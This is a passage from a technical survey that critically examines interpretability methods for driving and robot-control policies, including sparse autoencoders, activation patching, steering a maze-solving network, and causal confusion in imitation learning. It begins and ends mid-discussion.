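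The group also intervened on the policy's memory. Resetting it to zero every 30, 10 or 3 seconds gave success rates of 85, 80 and 75 per cent respectively. The paper compares these with 100 per cent in a set of 14 episodes, but the figures only fit sets of 20 episodes, for which the normal rate was 92.5 per cent. Compared with that rate, the largest drop is three or four extra failures.

The normal agent also has its memory reset once it comes within 2 metres of the goal. Without this reset, its success rate was only 40 per cent, partly because it tended to stop too early. The memory clearly affects what the agent does, sometimes for the worse. But a reset removes the map, any plan and the estimate of position together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

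In simulation, Janny and colleagues also changed how the robot responded to commands. Slower responses and altered damping reduced the success rate almost as much as errors in the wheel-based position estimate did. They take this as evidence that the agent predicts its motion and then corrects the prediction using its sensors. But an agent that made no predictions, and had only learned to brake at the right distance for one particular robot, would fail in the same way.

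Disturbing each input in turn showed that success depended mainly on the position estimate and distance scans, and much less on the colour camera. This fits the earlier finding that agents navigating to a given point rely less on vision.

| Conclusion | Evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The memory contains a short-range plan | Probe for future position | Decoding |
| The memory contains a local map | Probe for free space | Decoding |
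| The agent evaluates whole routes | Value function in one episode | Decoding |
| The memory affects navigation | Resetting the memory | Intervention on the memory |
| Success depends on how the robot moves | Changed response and damping | Intervention on the simulator |
| Success depends on position estimates and scans | Disturbed inputs | Intervention on the inputs |

The group found no evidence of correct long-term plans, and described the robot trying a route that a person could see was blocked. It is still unknown whether the robot uses the local map. One could test this by deleting the directions that carry the map at every step, checking with a new probe that the map is gone, and comparing the robot's behavior with its behavior when random directions are deleted. If deleting the map made the robot bump into walls that had left its sensors' view, but it still avoided the ones in front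 of it, that would show that it normally uses the map in its memory.

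## Finding and editing the internal features behind an action

A probe can find only what its trainers labeled, so it won't show that a planner's latent vector contains information about the car ahead braking unless someone has marked the frames where that happens. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels to break latent vectors into recurring parts, called features. Researchers then try to name these features. To test whether the policy uses a feature, they can change that feature alone, run the rest of the policy and see whether the action changes.

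### Why single units mix several meanings

A single activation in a latent vector, called a unit, often responds to several unrelated things. Training rewards a policy for its driving, not for giving each unit a single meaning. A network may also need to represent more features of the road than it has units. It can do this if each feature has its own direction, which is a pattern of activation across many units, and the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and it causes little interference between features as long as few are present at once.

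Here is an invented latent vector with two units and three features:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist ahead | 1 | 0 |
| Red light | 0 | 1 |
| Wet road | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Someone who tested unit 1 in dry weather would call it the cyclist unit, and would then see cyclists everywhere in the rain.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns a latent vector x into a list z of feature strengths, and a dictionary D, which holds one direction for each feature. Multiplying each direction by its strength and adding up the results gives a reconstruction of the original vector:

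x̂ = Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², while the policy's weights stay fixed. This loss alone would allow every feature to be active on every frame. Many autoencoders therefore apply a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

In the example above, suppose the encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, and k = 1. On a wet road, x is (0.6, 0.8), and the strengths are 0.6 for the cyclist, 0.8 for the red light and 1.0 for the wet road. The rule keeps only the wet-road strength, and 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs x exactly. When there is a cyclist, x is (1, 0) and the strengths are 1, 0 and 0.6, so the rule keeps only the cyclist strength.

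A distant cyclist and a red light at a dry junction could have strengths of 0.6 and 0.8. Together they produce (0.6, 0.8), the same vector as a wet road, and the autoencoder will encode them as a wet road. The reconstruction is perfect, so the training loss can't correct the mistake.

Even an accurate reconstruction may not preserve behaviour. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested this by inserting reconstructed vectors into π0.5, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. The model has 50 vectors for its upcoming movements. When these were averaged before the autoencoder was trained, the autoencoder explained more than 95 per cent of the variance, but inserting its reconstructions reduced the model's success rate on simulated tasks from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. Averaging had erased the differences between approaching an object, handling it and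 finishing the task.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching is the usual name for replacing an internal activation and rerunning the later layers, as in the swap test suggested for MoNet. Motzkus and Bernhard replace features with their averages, and define the influence of feature i on output h as

I_act(h, i) = mean over samples of |f_h(z) − f_h(z with zᵢ replaced by z̄ᵢ)|

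where f_h is the part of the network that leads from the features to output h, and z̄ᵢ is the feature's average strength over the dataset. This requires a new run of f_h for every feature and every sample.

Attribution patching is a faster estimate. One backward pass gives the gradient of an output with respect to all the features, and each gradient is then multiplied by the feature's distance from its average:

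α(h, i) = ∂f_h/∂zᵢ × (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)

Suppose a feature has a strength of 0.9 on one frame and 0.4 on average, and the gradient of the predicted collision score is −0.2. Then α is −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.10, so the feature's unusual strength lowers the score by about 0.10. To summarise many samples, Motzkus and Bernhard average the sizes of α and attach the sign of its mean:

I_attr(h, i) = mean|α| × sign(mean α)

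The estimate is exact if f_h is linear, but saturation can make it very inaccurate, as it does with gradient saliency maps. With the earlier output tanh(3z), a feature strength of 1 and an average of 0.2, attribution patching estimates a change of about 0.02, but replacing the feature with its average changes the output by 0.46.

Motzkus and Bernhard use attribution patching to shortlist twice as many features as they want, then activation patching to measure each one's effect. As with Kim and Canny's masking of attention blobs, the second stage can't recover what the first one missed, and changing one feature at a time understates the effect of features that can substitute for one another.

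### Autoencoders on two driving planners

Motzkus and Bernhard applied their autoencoders to GTRS and iPad, using the latent vector that each planner computes for a candidate trajectory just before scoring it. GTRS has separate output layers, called heads, for different aspects of driving, such as avoiding collisions, making progress and obeying traffic lights. iPad relies mainly on a single overall score, so its decisions are harder to break down.

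They trained twelve autoencoders on GTRS and inserted each into the planner, so that the heads received the reconstruction instead of the original vector. The table lists the five that used the plain top-k rule. The driving score combines the separate aspects of driving measured on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives. GTRS scored 0.524 without an autoencoder.

| Features in dictionary | k | Variance explained | Driving score |
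|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |

The chosen dictionary has 256 features. None of them was permanently inactive, and they matched the car's speed, acceleration and route command better than the features in the other dictionaries did. Larger dictionaries spread this information over more features. They were also more likely to memorise individual scenes, because the recordings cover a limited number of scenes.

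A dictionary of 256 features weakens the argument from superposition, because it is no larger than the vector it is supposed to separate into features. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend latent vectors of about 256 numbers. With k = 64, a quarter of the dictionary can be active at once, which is many features to examine to understand a single decision.

The last row of the table is also strange, because that autoencoder raised the driving score by 0.028 although nobody had deliberately removed anything. A reconstruction can't contain more information than the original vector, but it may have blurred something that harmed the driving, or small shifts in the scores may have favoured better trajectories by chance. Either way, this benchmark score can move by several hundredths for reasons unrelated to what any feature means.

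### Naming the features

Motzkus and Bernhard named features by looking for a common theme in the frames where each was strongest. They also clustered features that tended to be active together. One cluster responded to intersections and lane markings, another to following other road users, and a third to straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

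A feature's activation on a frame can differ from its contribution to the chosen trajectory's score. In one scene, feature 162 responded strongly to the yellow markings of a left-turn lane, but it lowered the score of the selected trajectory, which went straight. A list of the most active features would have suggested a left turn.

A third source of names was a relevance map for each feature. To make one, layer-wise relevance propagation runs backward from the score of the chosen trajectory to the autoencoder, where the relevance of every other feature is set to zero, and then continues to the image. In the same scene, the maps of two features marked the car in front, each at one of the two time steps that GTRS joins in its input image.

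Motzkus and Bernhard warn that these maps can deceive, for several reasons:

- The feature may describe the layout of the whole scene, which has no single location.
- It may encode lighting, hue or weather.
- It may be an "elsewhere" feature, which highlights everything except the object it responds to.
- It may depend on the car's own speed or command, which isn't in the image.
- The convolutional layers of GTRS and its wide input image tend to produce strong relevance in the centre of the picture, which can hide the real signal.

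The last problem is especially awkward for the "car ahead" features. The car ahead is usually in the centre of the picture too, so an artefact there would look like evidence that the features were named correctly.

Naming a feature from the frames that activate it most strongly can also miss part of what it responds to. For example, if a feature responds most strongly to stationary cars and less strongly to junctions in general, its top examples would include no junctions. Motzkus and Bernhard accept that giving every feature a clear name is generally not feasible.

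### Links from features to scores

After naming the features, Motzkus and Bernhard used patching to link the "car ahead" features to the heads of GTRS. For each feature, they calculated the links from the ten samples on which it was strongest, and kept only the links whose influence exceeded a set fraction of the largest influence on the same head.

The features influenced all the heads. Some of this influence makes sense, since a car in front limits progress, shows where the road is clear and may be a reason to change lane. When Motzkus and Bernhard repeated the calculation for trajectories likely to hit the car in front, the features had much more influence on the two collision heads. This supports the name "car ahead", because we would expect the increase if the name were right, and it could easily not have appeared.

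One of these features, number 58, also influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the training data, where a close car in front often means a queue at a light. If they are right, this is an example of causal confusion.

There are two reasons for caution. The threshold is relative to each head, so a link shows that a feature affects that score more than most other features do, but the effect may still be small. The feature's name may also be too narrow. If feature 58 represents "queue at a junction", we would expect it to influence the traffic-light score. Showing the planner a close car on a motorway, and then an empty junction with a red light, would help to test this.

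High scores on some heads are hard to explain. The traffic-light head outputs its maximum when the scene has no traffic light, and the collision heads do the same when nothing is in the way. Relevance methods trace an output back to whatever was active, but these outputs are high because something was absent. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future planners should predict violations and then convert them into scores.

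The simplest result didn't require naming any features. Removing the rear camera's image from iPad's input left the features unchanged, and the gradient from the planner's output to that camera was too small to measure. The plans therefore didn't depend on the rear camera in the cases tested.

Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that planning well on the training data doesn't require a rear view, and that other planners trained on NAVSIM may ignore it too. Another possible cause is iPad's design, which gathers information from the scene around its proposed trajectories. If nearly all of these trajectories lie ahead of the car, the planner may gather little information from behind it.

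### Removing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS by setting three features to zero on every frame. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads, which they took as a sign of possibly harmful behaviour. Features 59 and 71 correlated closely with it and also influenced several heads. Both columns below are for GTRS with the autoencoder inserted.

| Score | All features kept | Three features removed |
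|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The edited planner also beat the original GTRS, which scored 0.524. Its shortfall in staying within the drivable area halved, from 0.254 to 0.125. The benchmark calculated these scores from the chosen trajectories, so the gains can't have come simply from the planner predicting higher scores.

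Only the three features differed between the two columns, so the experiment shows that they causally influence which trajectory GTRS selects. It doesn't test whether feature names such as "car ahead" are right, because the paper identifies these three features only by number.

The experiment also does not establish whether the features were harmful. A negative influence on the heads is poor evidence of a fault, because a feature that detects a wall should lower the collision score of a trajectory heading into it. The evidence of harm is therefore the improved driving score, but progress also fell by 16 per cent, and Motzkus and Bernhard describe the edited planner as more conservative. Perhaps the three features only favoured faster trajectories, and the score improved because a slower planner leaves the road less often.

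To test whether removing the features did more than make the planner cautious, one could make the unedited planner more cautious, such as by penalising fast candidates, until its progress also falls to 0.538. If it then stays on the road as well as the edited planner, removing the features had no benefit beyond added caution. If the edited planner still does better, the features were probably doing some harm.

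The paper describes no control in which random features were set to zero. Such a control is especially important here because the driving score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552 across the unedited top-k autoencoders, a wider spread than the gain from the ablation. The score after the ablation, 0.593, is higher than any of these, but removing random sets of three equally active features, perhaps a hundred times, would show how unusual such a gain is.

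The paper also doesn't describe a separate set of drives for choosing the features. If Motzkus and Bernhard chose them using the same drives on which they reported the scores, the gain may be partly luck. They could have held out entire drives here, as they did when testing whether the features encoded the car's speed and command. They call the result an improvement in closed-loop behaviour, but elsewhere describe NAVSIM as an open-loop benchmark. It is still unknown how the edited planner would perform when its own choices affect what happens next.

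### Comparing image edits with feature edits

If a feature represents red lights, changing a light from green to red should strengthen it, and strengthening it directly should make the car brake. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, which appeared a few months later, tested both kinds of prediction on its single-camera planner. Its autoencoder has 384 features, at most 24 of which can be active on a frame.

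The researchers changed green lights to red and added stop signs and pedestrians, then recorded how each feature responded. Separately, they raised one feature at a time and measured the effect on braking. For the most responsive features, the two effects had the same sign in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation between them was 0.172, so a feature's response to the image changes accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on braking.

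The edits could be effective. In one example, turning the light red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. But the braking evidently doesn't come from a few features that each mean "stop", and may instead depend on combinations of features or on features that weaken when the light turns red.

A feature's correlation with behaviour in ordinary driving was also a poor predictor of what editing it would do. For each of 270 features, the researchers compared its correlation with an output to the change in that output when they raised the feature. The signs agreed for 56.7 per cent of features when the output was braking, and for only 40.3 per cent when it was the curvature of the path. Feature 137, the best for producing braking, belongs to a group that is most active when the car is driving fast and straight, yet raising it increased braking in every scene tested.

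The same researchers used the features to correct the planner's scores, which reduced its trajectory error by 3.44 per cent. A similar correction based on the original latent vector reduced the error by 2.74 per cent, so most of the benefit didn't require an autoencoder. All these tests were open-loop.

Some planners avoid the naming problem because their designers gave the internal vectors a meaning. SparseDrive has a separate vector for each road user it detects. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) removes these vectors one at a time and reruns only the planning head. Anyone can check which vehicle or pedestrian a vector represents, but the method can't reveal dependence on anything the designers didn't build a detector for.

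### Redirecting an agent in a maze

Editing activations has worked more convincingly on a smaller policy. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a convolutional network that takes a 64 × 64 pixel overhead image of a maze and moves an agent through it. Other researchers had trained the network by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right-hand corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

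In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the routes diverged predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. Both the number of steps to the cheese and the straight-line distance helped predict the choice, although only the steps should matter to an agent that has to walk round the walls.

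A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds to positions in the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels with high activations at the location of the cheese. They tested these channels by replacing the activations of all 11 with those from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the point where the routes diverge changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the different maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

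They also included the control that the GTRS ablation lacks. The table shows the average change in the agent's move probabilities across all open squares in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese made a difference only in the 11 chosen channels, which supports their label. But replacing these channels also had a considerable effect when the cheese did not move, so they must carry other information. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than their hypothesis predicts. The figures are small partly because most squares in a maze offer only one sensible move.

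Next they tried to send the agent to places of their choice. They removed the cheese, picked a target square, and set the activation in channel 55 for that square to +5.5. This changed only one number out of 32,768, but the agent often walked to the target. Setting the matching activation in all 11 channels to +1.0 worked slightly better.

The measure of success is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to the target. Averaged over every open square in 13 × 13 mazes, it was 0.647 for the single channel and 0.695 for all 11. These figures are per-step probabilities, not arrival rates. An agent that takes the right step with a probability of 0.647 each time has a 1.3 per cent chance of walking ten steps without deviating, though it may still arrive after a detour.

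The edit worked best for targets near the route to the top-right corner and became less effective the further targets were from that route. In some mazes the agent ignored the edited activation, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so Mini and colleagues conclude that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

In a further experiment, they ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, and took the difference between the two sets of activations as a "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The vector worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. Adding a similar vector for the top right-hand corner attracted the agent to that corner, but subtracting it did nothing.

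The 11 channels, which Mini and colleagues describe as representing a goal, seem closer to a perception feature, in the terms used earlier for driving policies. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the agent, and when activations were copied from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the agent often still headed for the corner. This suggests that the channels mark where the cheese is, and that the choice between cheese and corner depends on something else.

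A maze seen from above is also an easy case because each place keeps the same position in the image. In a car's camera, the scene shifts as the car moves, so to insert an imaginary obstacle, an engineer would have to move the edited activation on every frame.

### Activation editing in robot arms

Researchers later edited much larger policies and tested the edits on real robots. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) studied robot-arm control models built from language models. In each layer, each unit multiplies a fixed vector by the unit's activation and adds the result to the network's running total. The researchers looked up which words each fixed vector makes more likely, and selected groups of units associated with words such as "fast", "slow", "high" and "low". They held these units at a constant value while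 the robot worked.

In simulation, editing the "fast" units of the OpenVLA model produced arm movements that were 28 per cent larger on average than editing the "slow" units. Editing "up" units had far more effect in the later layers than in the early ones. On a real arm controlled by another model, π0-FAST, the "low" edit produced the lowest paths and the "slow" edit the smallest movements. Editing random units made little difference, which is good evidence that the choice of units mattered. But the "high" and "fast" edits produced movements much like those of the unedited model. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal movements as high and fast.

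The speed test on the real arm was effectively open-loop. The researchers computed the edited commands at every step, but the arm carried out only the unedited ones. The test therefore shows that the "slow" edit reduces the commanded movement along a normal path, but not whether a robot following the edited commands would finish the task. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of units can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". In the height test, the arm did carry out the edited commands.

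Holding an activation at a constant value also doesn't account for what the robot has already done. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a constant edit raised the height of the movement but didn't achieve a high success rate. The paper instead uses feedback to adjust the size of the edit during the task. A car would need similar feedback, because an edit meant to move it half a metre to the left has to stop once the car has moved that far, or the car will keep drifting.

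Grant and colleagues replaced much more of the computation. They recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them, step by step, while the model faced a different scene and instruction. π0.5 followed the recorded movement in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 simulated episodes. SmolVLA did so in 52.1 per cent of episodes and GR00T N1.5 in 57.0 per cent. In tests with a real arm, they made the recording and then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and closed its gripper there, either on air or on another block.

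Grant and colleagues conclude that the model's movements are tied to fixed coordinates rather than to the object. This is clearly true of the recorded activations, but the simulated tests of π0.5 gave the new scene little chance to influence the movement, because the researchers replaced the vectors for all 50 upcoming movements, in two late layers, at every step. A model that normally works out its path from the object's position would also replay the old path if someone overwrote the result of that calculation. Tests without any insertion are more direct evidence of the weakness, and Grant and colleagues cite one in which π0.5 succeeded at most 38 per cent of the time after objects had been moved slightly.

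The equivalent test on a driving policy would record its latent decision vectors during a left turn and insert them as the car approaches a junction that is ten metres further away. The vectors encode a recorded path if the car begins to turn ten metres too early, and something closer to a decision to turn left if it turns at the junction.

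## Reliance on the wrong cues, and warnings of failure

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can describe a policy that relies on the wrong cues. Imitation learning trains a policy to use whatever cues predict the driver's recorded actions, and some of the most predictive cues don't cause those actions. When a policy learns to act on such a cue, researchers call it causal confusion.

### The brake light on the dashboard

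*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both match the driver closely on recorded data, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

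Simple arithmetic shows why training would favour the light in this thought experiment. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and ten stops, each with 20 frames of braking. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A policy that copies the light is wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it makes 20 errors and is right 98 per cent of the time. A policy that watches for pedestrians but misjudges one frame in twenty is right only 95 per cent of the time. On the road, though, the first policy never brakes, because the light stays off until something else applies the brake.

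The dashboard light shows the previous action, but a policy can also infer that action from earlier frames, a memory or a speed reading. The resulting habit of repeating the last action is called the copycat problem. For example, in nearly every recorded frame where the car's speed is zero, such as when it is waiting at a red light, the driver keeps it stopped. A policy that learns to stay stopped whenever its speed is zero may never pull away.

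Hiding the misleading cue helps only if a better one is available. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard as a hidden common cause of both the driver's braking and the dashboard light. In the original illustration, the pedestrian is visible through the windscreen, so the second network can learn to brake for pedestrians. If the hazard were outside the camera's view, masking the dashboard would leave the network with no cue for when to brake.

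### Planting the previous action

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave some policies the expert's previous action, either as an extra input number or as a digit drawn on the game screen. Other policies got random noise in place of the number, or the ordinary screen. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations.

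When the policies acted on their own, those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match those without it or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action as a digit on the screen predicted the expert's moves better but played worse. A developer choosing between the two policies by their accuracy on recorded data would have picked the one that played worse.

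For driving, de Haan and colleagues rely on results that Wang, Devin and colleagues published in 2019. Two networks with the same architecture learned to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, and one also received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
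| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with more information predicted the recordings better but drove about half as far and collided more often. De Haan and colleagues consider this strong evidence of causal confusion. The result is consistent with that explanation, but the collision figures vary widely and, unlike in the Atari tests, nobody deliberately added a known false cue.

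### Searching for the right cues

The proposed remedy is to train a policy that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset works best in practice:

1. Compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers with a separately trained network, which is meant to give each number a single meaning.
2. Train the policy to imitate the expert while random subsets of these numbers are set to zero. The policy also receives a list of which numbers remain.
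3. Run the policy with different subsets and record the total reward for each run.
4. Use linear regression to estimate how much each number helps or hurts, and keep the ones that help.

Thirty numbers have about a billion possible subsets, but the regression needs only about 30 coefficients. If one number represented the brake light, runs that included it would tend to end badly, so the fitted regression would favor subsets without it.

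On the control tasks, this found the correct inputs within tens of runs. In Pong and UpNDown, it recovered all the reward lost to the planted digit. Asking an expert to label selected situations also worked on the control tasks, but not on the Atari games.

The method depends on each number having a single meaning. When De Haan and colleagues scrambled the inputs to one control task so that each number mixed several quantities, the reward fell from −137 to −145, and from −140 to −165 with expert labels. The latent vectors of driving policies often mix quantities in this way. The third step would also require a car to drive while ignoring, for example, everything that represents pedestrians, which is acceptable only in a simulator. The researchers tested the method only on these simple tasks and left realistic driving to future work.

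### Planning from the car's own speed

Modern planners usually receive the car's speed as a separate input, and on recorded data this may be almost all they need. If a car travels along a straight road at 10 metres per second, multiplying its speed by three predicts its position three seconds later to within a metre or so, without camera images. About 75 per cent of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, involve driving straight.

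*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Li, Yu and colleagues for the finding that planners can do exceptionally well on recorded data by relying on their own past motion. In closed loop, this reliance amplifies small deviations from the expert's path. Tang and colleagues aim to remove such false associations from VAD, a planner with separate vectors for objects, road features, other road users and the car itself.

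Their method draws on a formula from causal inference called backdoor adjustment. Let S be something in the scene, Y the decision, and Z a background condition that influences both:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_z P(Y | S, z) P(z)

The "do" means that someone sets S deliberately, rather than observing it where it happens to occur. For example, suppose drivers brake for a braking car ahead 90 per cent of the time at junctions and 60 per cent elsewhere. If 80 per cent of the recorded braking cars are at junctions, drivers brake in 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 per cent of the recorded cases. But if only 20 per cent of all driving is at junctions, the adjusted figure is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66 per cent. The recorded figure is higher because junctions account for a larger share of braking cars than of all driving.

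The formula requires knowing Z, but the recordings have no labels for it. As a substitute, CausalVAD clusters the vectors of an already trained VAD into 19 typical contexts: ten for objects, three for road features and six for other road users. Extra modules then estimate the part of each vector that could have been predicted from these contexts and subtract it.

On nuScenes, CausalVAD reduced the average trajectory error of a small version of VAD from 0.74 to 0.54 metres and its collision rate from 0.44 to 0.11 per cent. Tang and colleagues then gave both planners false speed readings to test their reliance on speed.

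| Speed given to the planner | VAD-tiny error | Increase | CausalVAD error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 0.74 m | | 0.54 m | |
| Half | 3.80 m | 3.06 m | 2.84 m | 2.30 m |
| One and a half times | 4.08 m | 3.34 m | 3.26 m | 2.72 m |
| Zero | 6.94 m | 6.20 m | 4.80 m | 4.26 m |
| 100 m/s | 18.31 m | 17.57 m | 6.01 m | 5.47 m |

The paper concludes that CausalVAD reduced the dependence on speed. For the first three false readings, CausalVAD's increase in error was 19 to 31 per cent smaller than VAD-tiny's, but a reading of zero still multiplied both planners' errors by about nine. CausalVAD was much better only when the false reading was 100 metres per second (360 kilometres per hour), which no car in the data would reach. None of the 19 contexts represents the car's own speed, so it isn't obvious why the method should reduce reliance on it.

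The test also can't distinguish using speed from misusing it. A good planner needs the car's speed as an input, and it should plan a shorter path if that input is set to zero while the car is moving. One could test whether a planner neglects its camera images by leaving the speed input unchanged, inserting a stopped lorry into the images, and checking whether the planner carries on at the same speed.

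In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator, CausalVAD completed 19.4 per cent of routes successfully, compared with 14.2 per cent for VAD-tiny and 48.6 per cent for DriveMoE, a planner built for closed-loop driving. The problem therefore persisted in 2026. Other planners from that year have related problems, such as the car-ahead feature that influenced a traffic-light score and the rear camera that had no effect on the plan.

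### From a sensible map to a sensible policy

Tang and colleagues also present attention maps as evidence. In one scene, a car cuts in from the side. VAD-tiny attends mostly to its own past path and fails to slow down, while CausalVAD attends to the other car and brakes. At least four things can undermine the common argument that a policy has learned the right reason because its map highlights the right object.

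**The map may be unfaithful.** Even if a policy brakes for the dashboard light, a map made from its activations may highlight a pedestrian, just as one may highlight the irrelevant tree in the toy steering policy. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a systematic review, gives a similar warning about attention weights. Patapati and colleagues, citing a survey, describe a driving example in which Grad-CAM highlighted road edges that the policy never used, but they give no details of the experiment.

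A saliency map can highlight the car in front without showing which property of the car makes the policy brake. Suppose three policies all brake for a car 15 metres ahead with its brake lights on. The first brakes whenever there is a car in the lane, the second when the gap is short, and the third when the brake lights are on.

| Change to the scene | Presence | Distance | Brake lights |
|---|---|---|---|
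| None | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| Remove the car | Doesn't brake | Doesn't brake | Doesn't brake |
| Move it to 60 metres, lights still on | Brakes | Doesn't brake | Brakes |
| Turn its lights off at 15 metres | Brakes | Brakes | Doesn't brake |

Masking the car corresponds to the second row, where all three policies behave identically. A perfectly faithful map of regions would therefore be the same for all three, even though the third policy would drive into a broken-down car with no lights. The policies behave differently only in the last two rows.

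**A planner may rely on a cue that is not in the image, such as its current speed.** Suppose a planner sets its speed for three seconds ahead to 0.95 times its current speed plus 0.05 times the speed that looks safe on camera. It is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stopped lorry, so the safe speed is zero and the planner chooses 19. Masking the lorry raises this to 20. No other region has any effect, so a map scaled from 0 to 1 gives the lorry the maximum score. The map ranks the regions correctly, but it doesn't show that the car is barely slowing down. Reporting the effect in metres per second, next to the effect of changing the speed input, would show that the planner relies mostly on its current speed.

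A saliency map drawn over the camera image cannot show how much a policy relies on its other inputs. Patapati and colleagues' own policy, XYZ-Drive, also uses an overhead map and the next waypoint, and its success rate fell from 95 to 84 per cent when it had only the camera. A saliency method that examines only the latest frame also misses cues in earlier frames, such as a cyclist who is now hidden behind a van.

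**The cues a policy relies on may change outside the training data.** *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) shows two saliency maps of the same steering network. In normal conditions, the highlighting forms two clusters along the edges of the lane. In conditions outside its training, much of the highlighting has moved to the background a few seconds before the car leaves the road. An engineer who checked only the first map would have missed this shift and could have approved the policy.

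An odd-looking map doesn't prove that a policy is bad, either. Among the steering networks that Du and colleagues trained, the one with regularly spaced blotches in its map had an open-loop test error of 0.071, compared with 0.099 for NVIDIA's architecture, whose map showed the lane markers that people expect.

Developers can also train a policy to produce sensible saliency maps. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (Porres, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) adds a training loss that guides attention, partly to make the maps more intuitive. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of human gaze during training to reduce causal confusion. Either approach may well improve the driving, but once training has rewarded a policy for highlighting pedestrians, a map that highlights them is weaker evidence that its braking depends on them.

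### What causes the action, and what should

What causes a policy's action is easily confused with what ought to cause it. De Haan and colleagues point out that an experimenter could test whether the brake light ought to cause braking by switching it on and off and watching the expert, whose braking wouldn't change. The same test on the policy would show whether the light causes the policy to brake.

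| Intervention | Policy that copies the light | Careful driver |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the light on an empty road | Brakes | Drives on |
| Put a pedestrian in the road with the light off | Drives on | Brakes |

A faithful saliency map can at best describe the middle column. It would highlight the dashboard light, and someone who can drive would have to recognise that as a fault. Human behaviour is an imperfect guide to what should cause an action, since drivers sometimes miss pedestrians too.

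When a map omits an important cue, it may be unclear whether the map or the policy is at fault. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) describes cases where a driving model's attention map gave too little weight to important parts of the scene, including a case that involved looking both ways before a right turn. The paper acknowledges that the attention model may have failed to explain the situation. Changing the traffic on the neglected side and rerunning the policy would show which was wrong. The map was wrong if the action changes, and the policy was wrong if the action stays the same when a careful driver would wait.

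### ThirdEye's warnings

Saliency maps can also be used to raise an alarm when they start to look unusual, without anyone having to interpret them. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes an early version, in which a second network learned to predict PilotNet's steering error from its saliency maps. This network did better than one trained on the camera images, including at detecting errors of more than five degrees.

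That method needs examples of large errors to learn from. ThirdEye needs only normal driving. Stocco and colleagues built it for the DAVE-2 steering network and tested it in a simulator from Udacity. It works as follows:

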